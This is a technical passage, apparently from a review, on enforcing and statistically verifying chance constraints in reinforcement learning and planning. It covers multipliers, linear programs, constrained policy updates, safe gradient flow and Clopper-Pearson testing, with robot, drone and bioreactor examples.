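Predictive control, which replans at every step with a known model, is a fairer comparison. It also uses the union bound. Peng and colleagues' method earned 15% more reward than predictive control at the 90% level, but only 4% more at the 99.9% level.

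The new method uses a fixed penalty schedule instead of learning a multiplier. Each update simulates 8,192 runs, measures the failure probability p, and adds a penalty of b/2 times the square of any excess of p over δ, with b rising to 10,000. The gradient of this penalty requires ∇p, for which Peng and colleagues substitute the gradient of the summed risk E[K]. The method therefore uses the true failure probability to determine when it stops reducing risk, but reduces risk as if every unsafe step mattered. In Schmid and colleagues' known-model example, this combination achieved only about 30% of the possible saving.

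A quadratic penalty acts on the policy only while the failure rate is above the limit, so the failure rate tends to settle slightly above it, by the correct multiplier divided by b. With a multiplier of 20 and b = 10,000, the excess is 0.2 percentage points. This hardly matters if the limit is 10%, but it would triple the failure rate if the limit is 0.1%. Peng and colleagues argue that missing the limit slightly makes little difference, and they report fluctuations within 0.5% of the threshold, but half a percentage point is five times the 0.1% limit.

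With a fixed penalty, policies can change abruptly as the penalty weight changes. No run failed at a weight of 20, but only 0.18% of runs were safe at a weight of 10. Peng and colleagues found no weight that made 90% of runs safe.

### Damping the swings

The multiplier λ often oscillates because it responds late. It keeps rising while the risk is above the limit, so it peaks just as the risk falls back to the limit, and the policy overshoots to a risk below it.

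For example, let x be the amount by which the risk exceeds the allowance, and suppose that each unit of extra risk lowers the cost by one unit, so the correct multiplier λ is 1. At each update, the learner raises x by α(1 − λ) and then raises λ by ηx. With α = η = 0.1, and ignoring the floor of zero on λ, x and λ circle around their correct values about once every 63 updates and never settle.

Control engineers call this correction integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors. Peng and colleagues' squared penalty acts as proportional control, which responds immediately to the current error but never fully removes it. A later paper from the same group, *Model-Based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2024), adds the two together. In the example, if λ + 0.5x replaces λ as the multiplier, the swings halve about every 27 updates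 and the risk still converges to the limit. The method also restricts how much the running sum can grow while the policy is far from safe, which addresses the problem of λ rising early and then taking tens of thousands of updates to fall.

The proportional term does not help with rare failures. It responds only to the latest batch, so with δ = 0.001 and 100 runs per batch, every chance failure directly raises the multiplier.

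### Policies that toss a coin between two actions

Better control of λ can't make the delivery robot settle either, because neither of its options has a failure probability of 5%. The robot needs a policy that can choose randomly between them. *Flipping-Based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen et al., 2024) uses a policy that produces two candidate actions for each state and the probability of choosing one over the other. The delivery robot would learn the actions "stay" and "deliver" and a 4.04% probability of staying. Shen and colleagues prove that some optimal policy has this form, and they train such policies with existing algorithms by replacing the chance constraint with a conservative limit on expected cost.

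Using two actions also avoids a problem with the usual Gaussian policy, which samples actions around a single mean. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or right, averaging the two options steers it into the obstacle.

The policy chooses randomly between two actions at every step, whereas a mixed policy makes one random choice before the run. A vehicle that has started to pass on the left must not turn right at the next step, so the network has to learn two actions that both make sense from the vehicle's new position.

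### Certifying a policy before choosing it

All the learning methods above date from before 2025, and none certifies the policy the engineer finally uses. More recent algorithms still have trouble enforcing the constraint, as Tangri and Calliess's did on two of its three tasks. Safe gradient flow corrects each policy step directly, so it does not need a multiplier that builds up over time. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead prove an upper bound on the risk of every candidate policy and choose among those whose bound satisfies the constraint.

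Their constraint limits the probability that the discounted total cost of a run exceeds a budget d. It would be a trajectory chance constraint without discounting, given a cost of 1 per unsafe step and d below 1. With discounting, late failures may not count as violations. In one of their tests, where γ = 0.95 and d = 0.5, a visit to the unsafe state after step 13 is not a violation, although hardly any runs last that long.

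The certificate is a table that gives the probability that the budget runs out from each state, remaining budget and time step. The remaining budget plays the same role as the safety flag, so dynamic programming can fill in the table backwards. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only raise the computed risk.

This algorithm uses no multiplier. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it samples every state-action pair n times in a simulator that can start from any state. It builds a confidence set around each estimated distribution and computes each table entry using the worst distribution in the set. With high probability, all the sets contain the true distributions, and the table then bounds the risk of every policy at once. The guarantee therefore still holds when the learner uses the data to choose the policy with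 the highest estimated return among those whose certified risk is sufficiently below δ. If no policy qualifies, the learner returns "unresolved".

With high probability, the chosen policy meets the original constraint, and its return is close to that of the best policy with a safety margin of ρ. Up to logarithms, the number of samples needed is proportional to

(number of state-action pairs) × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

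where ε is the permitted loss of return, and Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states. It also assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, which is NP-hard in general for deterministic policies. In the experiments, the planner simply tries every policy on a list of 145 or 256.

One experiment controls a battery in a simulated power network with 14 nodes and limits the probability of excessive overload to 15%. With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm never returned a policy. With 5,000 samples per pair (4.4 million in total), it found the best policy on the list in all 60 trials. Every policy it returned met the limit. A learner that limited the expected cost through Markov's inequality needed at least 20,000 samples per pair to return anything, but the best policy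 it could have found was only 0.2% worse. In a second, invented problem with a limit of 13%, using Markov's inequality in this way reduced the return by 11%.

Lu and Yi's other algorithm needs no model or table. It follows likelihood-ratio gradients of the return and the failure probability, with a squared penalty of fixed weight. Multipliers appear only in the analysis, which measures how nearly the result satisfies the conditions for a local optimum. After training, the algorithm randomly picks one of the policies it produced and tests it on fresh runs. It accepts the policy if the measured failure rate plus a margin is at most δ, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

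Training on the invented problem took 168 million runs. The last policy had a failure probability of 12.8%, above the learner's target of 12.3%. A fixed penalty leaves this kind of shortfall, so the target was set stricter than the required limit to allow for it. The randomly chosen policy had a true failure probability of 12.60%. It failed in 12.62% of 602,267 test runs. Adding the margin gave 12.79%, so the algorithm accepted the policy. Its return was 2.5% below that of the best deterministic policy and about 5% below that of the best randomised one that Lu and Yi found.

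The test works for any policy, including one from a primal-dual loop, but the number of runs it requires depends strongly on the allowance ρ. For one constraint, it requires 2 ln(2/ζ)/ρ² runs, where ζ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. With δ = 0.001, ρ = 0.0005 and ζ = 0.05, that is about 30 million runs. This formula applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not take advantage of failures being rare. An exact test for a small proportion would need only tens of thousands of runs to confirm that a policy with a failure probability of 0.05% is within a limit of 0.1%.

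## Enforcing the substitute without a multiplier

Lu and Yi's first algorithm and most planners enforce their limits without a multiplier. The substitute and the method of enforcing it are separate choices, and most combinations are possible. Ono and colleagues use a multiplier to enforce a limit on the sum over time steps, while Ono and Williams convert that limit into distances that an ordinary solver can handle. Yang and colleagues enforce a CVaR limit with a multiplier, while Lew and colleagues pass theirs to a solver. Tangri and Calliess enforce a bound from Cantelli's inequality by restricting each policy update.

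Two substitutes are therefore hard to compare unless they are enforced the same way. Li and colleagues gave both the union bound and their box to a solver, so the difference in cost comes mainly from the approximation. Peng and colleagues changed both the substitute and the enforcement, which is one reason their results provide little evidence about the union bound itself.

### Passing the constraints to a solver

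Once a planner has turned each share of the allowance into a safety distance, it can give those distances to a numerical solver as ordinary constraints, along with the original cost. The solver either returns a plan that meets the constraints to within a small tolerance or reports that it found none. Many solvers compute a multiplier for each constraint internally, but the user never has to choose one. Afterwards, each multiplier gives the rate at which the cost would fall if its constraint were looser, which shows where a larger share of the allowance would help most.

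If the constraints are linear, the solver can also prove that no plan meets them. Suppose a vehicle takes ten steps along a corridor with a wall on each side, the corridor is four standard deviations wide at one step, and δ = 0.05. With equal shares, each of the 20 constraints gets 0.25% of risk, so the vehicle must stay at least 2.81 standard deviations from each wall. This requires a corridor at least 5.6 standard deviations wide, so no plan meets the constraints.

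This proves only that the substitute has no solution. In the middle of the corridor, the vehicle hits a wall with probability 4.6%. If the walls are far away at the other nine steps, a plan through the middle meets the original 5% limit, and a planner that optimised the shares would find it.

A solver's report that no plan exists is less reliable when the vehicle has to go around an obstacle. The problem is then nonconvex, and a local solver may stop without finding a plan even though one exists.

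### Solving a finite model as a linear program

For a known model with finitely many states and actions, the planner can optimise over all policies at once. Let f_t(s, a) be the probability that a run is in state s at step t and takes action a there. As *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out, every policy produces frequencies that are non-negative and satisfy

Σ_a f_t(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) × f_{t−1}(s′, a′).

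The left side is the probability of being in s at step t, and the right side is the probability of arriving there. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) calls a version of this equation the probability conservation constraint. The expected cost and the expected number of unsafe steps are both weighted sums of the frequencies, so minimising the cost while limiting the number of unsafe steps is a linear program. To recover a policy, the planner divides f_t(s, a) by the sum of f_t over all actions in s, which gives the probability of choosing a in s at step t.

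For the delivery robot with an allowance of 5%, the program is to minimise 100 × f(deliver) subject to

f(deliver) + f(stay) = 1 and 0.01 × f(deliver) + f(stay) ≤ 0.05.

The solution is the familiar mixture that stays put on 4.04% of runs, and the planner finds it without searching over λ.

The multiplier λ is still a variable in the linear program's dual, a second program with the same optimal value, which *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out. Schmid and colleagues (2024) use this dual form to impose the original chance constraint instead of the sum. Their program includes the safety flag in the state and finds the best λ and the value of every state together. The method then mixes two of the policies that are optimal at that λ, the one with the lowest cost and the safest one. The same approach covers tasks in which the system must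 also reach a target, if the flag has a third value for runs that have succeeded.

The starting state enters the program as fixed data, so a policy that meets the limit from one start may violate it from another. The best multiplier also changes with the starting state, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* points out.

Problem size is the main obstacle. In Ono and colleagues' Mars example, the second stage has four million states and allows a correction of up to 20 m. If the lander can aim for any one-metre cell within that distance, this stage alone needs about five billion variables. Schmid and colleagues suggest approximating the value function with a limited set of basis functions, which makes larger problems manageable, but the solution is no longer exact.

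### Restricting each policy update

A learner with a neural network can't list its states, but it can refuse any update that would break the estimated constraint. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a widely used method of this kind. Write G for the quantity under the limit, J for the cost and v for the proposed change in the network's parameters. At each update the learner solves

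minimise ∇J·v subject to (G − δ) + ∇G·v ≤ 0,

and keeps the new policy within a trust region, a set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. The solution involves a multiplier, but the learner computes it from scratch at each update. The multiplier therefore cannot lag behind the policy, as it does in the primal-dual loop. A final check shortens the step if the new policy appears to break the constraint.

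Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay inside a narrower region. With their method, the constrained cost moved almost directly to the limit and stayed near it. A primal-dual learner with the same trust region often overshot or undershot. On a four-legged robot, it roughly satisfied the constraint until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, and then the cost jumped because the multiplier was too low for the new behaviour. Fixed penalties did worse, as the robot ignored the constraint when the penalty weight was 1 and never learned to earn reward when it was 5.

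The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. After one update, the expected discounted cost can exceed the limit by as much as

√(2r) × γA/(1 − γ)²,

where r is the size of the trust region and A is the largest change in expected future cost that the new choice of action causes in any state. With r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400A. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is empty unless A is below about 0.07. The practical record is also mixed. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) cites benchmark tests from 2019 in which the method failed to satisfy its constraint.

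### Robust safe gradient flow

A newer method replaces the trust region with a condition on the step itself. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proposed an early version, which aims to give the learner a safe policy whenever training stops. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) extended it to off-policy learning, which can use runs collected under other policies. Mestres and colleagues (2026) extended the method to trajectory chance constraints and to the biased estimates that practical algorithms produce.

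Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and estimate G, ∇G and ∇J.
2. Find the v closest to −∇J, the direction that lowers the cost fastest, among those that satisfy α(G − δ) + ∇G·v + (β/2)|v|² ≤ 0.
3. Change the parameters by hv, where h is the step size.

The first term of the condition lets G rise by only a fraction of the remaining gap when the policy is within the limit, and requires G to fall when the policy is over it. The last term requires extra margin for long steps, because ∇G describes G only near the current policy. The permitted values of v form a ball, so step 2 has an explicit solution and needs no iterative solver.

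For example, a policy might have one parameter, with ∇J = −1, ∇G = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 1. The cost alone would give v = 1.

| G − δ | Permitted values of v | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −1.02 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | −0.98 to −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.30 | none | −0.50 |

In the last row, the policy is so far over the limit that no v satisfies the condition. The learner then ignores the cost and sets v to −∇G/β, which only reduces the violation.

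### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that the step sizes are small enough, that step 2 has a solution at every update, and that the estimates are unbiased. With probability at least 1 − Kq, a policy that starts within the limit then exceeds it by no more than

c = ε + ε²/(2α(β − Lh))

at any point during K updates. Here ε is the permitted error in the estimates, q is the chance that one update's estimates miss that accuracy, L measures how quickly ∇G changes, and h is the largest step size. Bias in the estimates makes c larger. If the first policy is over the limit, its initial excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh per update, until only c remains. A designer who wants no violation at all can tighten the limit by c.

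The number of runs per update must be at least

N = 2dB² ln(4d/q)/ε²,

where d is the number of parameters and B bounds each component of the gradient estimate from a single run. (A second condition, on the estimate of G, is usually easier to meet.) In one of the experiments below, the network has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and training takes about 6,000 updates. With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence over the whole of training, the formula requires about 800 million runs per update. With B = 0.01 it requires about 80,000. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations, and ran each for only 24 steps per update.

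The other settings for the humanoid robot weaken the guarantee further. With α = 0.00002, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, c is above 250, whereas the discounted cost can't exceed 100. An initial excess would shrink by only about 6% over 6,000 updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs and the step size. They also acknowledge having no tight bounds on the bias, and describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

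### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The theory covers the exact failure probability, but Mestres and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. They found that the exact failure indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse, so they trained on a smoothed union-bound cost with discounting. The experiments therefore test the enforcement method with a conservative substitute and do not recover any failure allowance that the union bound wastes.

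In practice, the method filters the updates from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. If an update satisfies the condition in step 2, the learner keeps it. Otherwise, the learner replaces it with the nearest update that does.

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulated ten-second episodes with a risk allowance of 10%. Mestres and colleagues made their widest comparison on the squatting task, which required the robot to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. PPO-Lagrangian in the table is PPO with a learned multiplier.

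| Alternative method | Safety of safe gradient flow | Task reward of safe gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | better | better |
| PPO-Lagrangian | better | very similar |
| PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty | similar | similar |

Mestres and colleagues measured safety by the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the right measure for a trajectory constraint. They plotted this share as training curves over five random seeds but stated no values, so the results show how the methods rank but not how much of the allowance each one used. On the walking task, safe gradient flow violated the constraints much less often than unconstrained PPO and eventually earned a similar reward.

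The last row of the table suggests that the advantage over a fixed penalty is easier tuning. A fixed penalty works as well once the designer has found the right weight, but that weight depends heavily on the task.

The second robot, a Crazyflie drone, had to fly between targets among moving obstacles. Coming within 10 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the arena counted as a violation, and the allowance was 5%. Safe gradient flow kept the violation rate low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties achieved a comparable return but violated the constraint more often, and raising the penalties made it unstable. Mestres and colleagues report that their method's parameters needed little tuning here, though α was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid.

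Both robots then ran their policies on hardware without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed in the arena. These demonstrations show that the policies transfer, but confirming a 5% limit would take far more flights.

### When no policy can meet the limit

If the delivery robot's allowance is 0.5% but even its safest option fails on 1% of runs, the linear program has no solution, and the solver reports this at once. This proves that no policy in the model meets the allowance, since every policy corresponds to a set of frequencies and no set of frequencies satisfies the program's constraints. Conversely, any feasible solution implies a policy that meets the constraints, as *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves for systems in continuous time.

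A primal-dual learner does not report that a problem is infeasible. The robot delivers on every run, the measured risk stays half a percentage point above the limit, and λ rises by 0.005η per update indefinitely. In theory, this endless rise is a sign of infeasibility. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier, while *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the best multiplier is finite if some policy meets the limit with room to spare. But after any finite number of updates, an engineer sees only that λ is still rising, which also happens early in training on problems that do have a solution. The side effect is fairly benign, because a very large λ makes the learner optimize almost entirely for safety.

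Learners with restricted updates switch to recovery steps. Constrained policy optimisation and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) both take a step aimed only at lowering the constrained cost. Tangri and Calliess use two levels of recovery. If no policy in the trust region has an average cost within the budget, the learner reduces the average. If some policy there does, but none satisfies Cantelli's condition, the learner works on that condition instead. They note that none of their updates, including the normal one, guarantees that the probability of exceeding the budget stays within its limit. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) makes gradual improvement its main principle and does not try to move the policy directly into the permitted set.

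A recovery step does not prove that the problem has no solution, since the current policy may just be too far from a safe one. Safe gradient flow can also appear to converge when the problem has no solution. Near the least risky policy, ∇G approaches zero, and so does the recovery step −∇G/β. If the delivery robot learns its probability of staying through the usual logistic function, the updates shrink as the failure rate approaches 1%. The policy then barely changes, although it still fails twice as often as permitted. The guarantee on violation does not apply, because it assumes that step 2 always has a solution.

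With a known model, an engineer can rule this out beforehand by computing the safest policy and comparing its failure probability with δ, as Schmid and colleagues do. Without a model, the nearest equivalent is to train once for safety alone and measure the failure rate on fresh runs. If the rate is clearly below δ, the limit is achievable. If it is higher, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the learner may be too weak to reach it.

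## Measuring the unused allowance and recovering it

Simulation can estimate the failure probability p of any finished policy, whichever substitute and method of enforcement produced it. The estimate may show that the policy meets the limit even if training gave no guarantee. It also gives the unused allowance, which a designer can use to decide how far to relax a substitute that is stricter than necessary.

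### Testing a finished policy

The test has five steps:

1. Fix the policy. If it is a mixed policy, make a new draw for every run.
2. Choose the number of runs, n, and the permitted chance ζ of accepting a policy that breaks the limit.
3. Simulate n new runs, each with its own starting state and disturbances.
4. Count the failed runs, k.
5. Compute an upper confidence limit on p, and accept the policy if this is at most δ.

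Estimating the failure probability requires counting failed runs, not unsafe steps. With policy B, 1,000 runs of ten steps contain about 20 failed runs and 100 unsafe steps. Dividing 100 by the 10,000 steps gives 1%, half the true failure probability. Treating the steps as separate trials would also make the estimate look too precise, because the five unsafe steps in a failed run belong to one event.

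Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, set out the exact limit for step 5. It is the largest p for which

P(at most k failures in n runs) ≥ ζ.

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. If the true failure probability is above δ, the test accepts the policy with probability at most ζ, regardless of the robot's complexity or the distribution of the disturbances. Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots by recomputing them for 1,000 batches of 100 runs. With ζ set to 20%, the bounds held in at least 80% of the batches.

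A common shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured failure rate, but it lacks the exact limit's guarantee. After five failures in 10,000 runs, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 0.087%, so the policy would pass if the allowed failure rate were 0.1%. The exact upper limit is 0.105%, so the policy would not pass. After no failures, the shortcut gives an upper limit of zero, even if there were only ten runs.

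### How many runs a test needs

If no run fails, the policy passes the exact test when (1 − δ)^n ≤ ζ. For δ = 0.1% and 95% confidence, this takes 2,995 runs, and each failure raises the number required.

| Failures seen | Runs needed to show p ≤ 5% | Runs needed to show p ≤ 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,290 |
| 4 | 181 | about 9,150 |

In the strictest of Ono and colleagues' grid tests, the policy failed in six of 10,000 runs. The measured failure rate is 0.06%, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.13%, so the test does not establish that the true rate is within the 0.1% limit. A policy that fails on exactly 0.1% of runs would have six or fewer failures in 13% of such tests. The unused allowance could be anywhere from zero to about 0.08 percentage points.

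A policy also has to be well within the limit to pass reliably. If it fails on 0.05% of runs, half the permitted 0.1%, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 44% with 10,000 runs and at most four failures allowed, and to 92% with 30,000 runs and at most 20 failures allowed. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe, especially if the test was short.

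### Relaxing the substitute

A designer who finds a large unused allowance can relax the substitute, for example by raising the threshold of a sum or a CVaR, or by multiplying every safety distance by a factor below 1. The designer then computes a new policy and repeats the process until the upper confidence limit on p is just below δ.

If every failed run contains five unsafe steps, as with policy B, raising the limit on E[K] from 0.05 to 0.25 allows failure on the full 5% of runs. But a limit of 0.25 also admits a policy that fails on 25% of runs with one unsafe step each. The relaxed substitute is no longer a conservative approximation, so the guarantee comes entirely from the test. Every new policy needs its own test, because optimising under a looser limit may produce a different kind of failure.

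Relaxing the threshold does not change how the substitute ranks policies, so a looser limit on the sum over time steps may recover only part of the possible saving, as in Schmid and colleagues' comparison of penalties.

The worst margins of the test runs can help estimate how far to relax the constraint. Vincent and colleagues use ranked values like these to bound the value at risk. With δ = 5%, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the test allows up to 38 failures, so the 39th-largest worst margin is an upper confidence limit on the value at risk. If that margin is −0.3 m, a plan 0.3 m closer to the boundary would have failed on at most 38 of these runs, provided that the move raises every margin by 0.3 m. With a feedback policy, the change in margins is harder to predict, so this figure is only a first guess.

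The test itself leaves some allowance unused, because the measured failure rate has to be below δ. For δ = 1% and 99% confidence, a test of 500 runs permits no failures, a test of 10,000 runs permits about 77 (0.77%), and a test of 100,000 runs permits about 927 (0.93%).

### Back-offs for a bioreactor

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, build this kind of adjustment into training. Their method tunes back-offs, the same kind of safety distance that Mowbray and colleagues used later:

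1. Train a policy without back-offs and simulate 500 runs.
2. For each constraint and time step, set the starting back-off to the difference between a high quantile of the constraint function and its mean.
3. Multiply all the starting back-offs by a common factor and train again, with a fixed penalty for breaking the tightened constraints.
4. Simulate 500 runs and compute the lower confidence limit on the probability of a safe run.
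5. Raise the factor if this limit is too low and reduce it if the limit is higher than necessary. Return to step 3 until the limit matches the requirement.

The starting back-offs come from measured quantiles, so they already reflect the shape of the distribution, unlike the much larger Cantelli margins that Mowbray and colleagues started from. The penalty weight affects the policy's performance but not the guarantee, because the test comes after training.

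The example is a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce phycocyanin, a pigment. The controller sets the light and the nitrate inflow. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass must both stay below their limits throughout the batch with 99% probability, tested at 99% confidence. The starting concentrations and three growth parameters vary from run to run. The final product concentration was 0.159 with back-offs and 0.172 without them, but the policy without back-offs broke both constraints.

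At these settings, the upper limit on p after 500 runs is 0.92% with no failures and 1.32% with one, so a single failure moves it from below 1% to above. The search can't meet its stated tolerance because no number of failures puts the limit within 0.01 percentage points of 1%.

A follow-up paper, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), uses a separate factor for each constraint and 1,000 runs per test. It chooses the factors by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier attempts and uses it to pick the next one. One version of the task uses the known equations of the process, and the other uses a model fitted to eight simulated batches.

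| | Known equations | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety | 99% | 95% |
| Measured safety without back-offs | 51% | 24% |
| Measured safety with back-offs | 100% | 97% |
| Product without back-offs | 0.167 | 0.171 |
| Product with back-offs | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The confidence margin explains most of the difference between the required and the measured safety. To establish a 5% limit on failures at 99% confidence, a test of 1,000 runs can have at most about 34 failures, or a measured safety of 96.6%. For the 1% limit, three failures put the upper confidence bound almost exactly at 1%, and the measured safety of 99.7% would round to the reported 100%. If both tests used 99% confidence, the back-offs recovered nearly all the allowance they could with tests of this size.

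The back-offs reduced the amount of product by about 2% with the known equations and 11% with the fitted model. These figures compare a safe policy with one that breaks the constraints in at least about half of its runs. Neither paper includes a policy trained with an ordinary conservative substitute, so the results do not show how much product the adjustment saved.

### Why repeated attempts need a correction

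The 99% confidence in these tests applies to one policy tested once. The search in the follow-up took up to 13 rounds, and an unsafe policy could pass by luck in each one. If 13 policies were all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passed would be about 12% instead of 1%.

Choosing the policy with the lowest measured failure rate also biases the estimate of its risk downward. Suppose 20 policies each fail on 1% of runs, and an engineer tests each on 1,000 runs. The average number of failures is ten, but the policy with the fewest will typically have about five, so it will appear half as risky as it is. Testing a policy on its training runs is worse, because the policy has adapted to those runs.

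Restarting the count after a failure has a similar effect. A policy that fails on 0.2% of runs will eventually complete 2,995 safe runs in a row, after about 200,000 runs on average. An engineer who reports only the final 2,995 would wrongly conclude that the policy meets a 0.1% limit.

The simplest repair is to tune on one set of runs, choose a single policy, and test it once on new runs. If the policy fails and the engineer goes back to tuning, the next test counts as a second attempt. An engineer who expects several attempts can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides ζ by the planned number of attempts. By the union bound, the chance that any unsafe policy passes is then at most ζ. The correction increases the number of runs per attempt only moderately. Showing p ≤ 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure for a single attempt, about 5,560 per attempt for 13 attempts,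 and about 7,600 per attempt for 100.

For the bioreactor in the follow-up, correcting for 13 attempts would raise the minimum number of test runs from 459 to 714. Vincent and colleagues report that they also needed a correction when choosing among several policies for a simulated robot hand handling an egg of uncertain mass and friction.

### A planner that exploits its own samples

*CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) plans trajectories for robots that have to avoid uncertain obstacles. The planner draws N possible positions or motions of the obstacles, then tries many trajectories within a single calculation, searching for the fastest one that collides in no more than a set number of these samples. Each sample counts at most once, however often the trajectory collides in it, so the method needs no union bound.

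Allowing δN collisions in N samples would let a trajectory whose true risk is just above δ pass about half the time. The search makes this worse because it compares many trajectories and keeps the fastest one that passes, which favours trajectories that happen to avoid the sampled obstacles but would hit others.

Brudermüller and colleagues correct for this by lowering the collision limit. They set it to the largest k for which a trajectory with a risk of exactly δ would have k or fewer collisions with probability at most 5%. For δ = 5%, the planner may accept one collision in 100 samples instead of five, or 38 in 1,000 instead of 50. The exact test for a finished policy uses the same limits.

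To measure the effect, they planned 100,000 paths at each setting past one obstacle whose position was uncertain, then estimated each path's collision probability from 10,000 new samples.

| Limit, δ | Samples, N | Collisions allowed in the planner's samples | Average collisions in new samples | Paths over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
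| 20% | 100 | 13% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 17.8% | 17.9% | 5.7% |

With 100 samples and a 5% limit, the paths collided more than twice as often in new samples as the planner had allowed in its own. With 1,000 samples, the difference almost disappeared, and the paths used 3.9 percentage points of the allowance instead of 2.2.

The padding should keep the share of paths over the limit to at most 5%. Across the 20 settings that Brudermüller and colleagues tried, the share ranged from 3.3% to 7.5% and was slightly above 5% in most. Padding alone cannot guarantee 5% because its formula assumes that the path does not depend on the samples. Errors in the measured collision rates may also account for some of the excess.

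Brudermüller and colleagues derive a second bound that covers every possible path at once, so it does not require this assumption. It is far too strict to be useful here. With 1,000 samples and a limit of 25%, it allows only nine collisions, whereas the padded limit allows 227. With a limit of 20% or less, it accepts no path.

Testing the finished path on new samples restores the exact guarantee. A robot that replans several times a second has little time to retry, so Brudermüller and colleagues advise limiting the number of attempts and switching to a recovery controller if no path passes.

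Replanning also makes the limit apply to each plan instead of the whole trip. In simulations with four or five moving obstacles, none of the robot's trips ended in a collision when the limit per plan was 5%. Each plan covered five seconds, but the robot followed it for only a quarter of a second before replanning. Brudermüller and colleagues think this makes the robot more cautious than necessary, because it avoids possible collisions that later plans could have dealt with.

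### When the model is wrong

More runs reduce the statistical error but not the model error. Ten million simulated runs estimate the simulator's failure probability very precisely, but the real system's may be different. The substitute bounds have the same weakness, because they are conservative only for systems that match their assumptions. A bound computed from the wrong noise distribution can fall below the true risk.

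The table gives the margins for a Gaussian worst margin with δ = 5%, assuming that the mean is correct but the designer has underestimated the standard deviation σ.

| Margin | Failures if σ is correct | Failures if the true σ is 20% larger | Largest increase in σ that still meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 1.645σ | 5% | 8.5% | none |
| CVaR, 2.06σ | 2.0% | 4.3% | 25% |
| Chernoff, 2.45σ | 0.72% | 2.1% | 49% |
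| Cantelli, 4.36σ | 0.00065% | 0.014% | 165% |

The unused allowance thus gives some protection against model error, and recovering it in simulation removes that protection. A policy that uses its whole allowance in the simulator will exceed the limit if the real noise is any larger than the simulated noise. Smaller allowances are more sensitive to this error. At δ = 0.1%, a 20% increase in σ raises the failure probability under the exact margin to 0.5%, five times the limit.

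Leaving the allowance unused is a poor way to prepare for model error, because the amount left unused depends on the substitute and on how failures cluster, not on how well we know the noise. It is better to state how wrong the model might be and tighten the limit accordingly. Vincent and colleagues assume in their basic test that the simulator is exact, but they acknowledge that this never quite holds in practice and extend their bounds to tolerate a specified difference between simulation and reality.

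In the simplest version, the designer assumes that no event's probability differs by more than ν between simulation and reality. The real failure probability is then at most the simulated one plus ν. With a failure limit of δ = 5% and ν = 2%, a simulated failure probability of 3% is low enough. With δ = 0.1%, ν would have to be below 0.1%, and few simulators can be shown to be that accurate. For rare failures, it is more practical to bound the ratio of real to simulated failure probability. If failure is at most twice as likely in reality as in simulation, a simulated probability of 0.05% is enough to meet a 0.1% limit. The designer still needs real data to justify the factor of two.

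There is little evidence on how much model error matters in practice. Petsagkourakis and colleagues do not say whether the 1,000 test runs for the bioreactor task with the fitted model used that model or the equations of the process. If they used the model, the measured safety of 97% may not hold for the process itself. Mowbray and colleagues tested their controller on both their model and their process, but the process was also a simulation.

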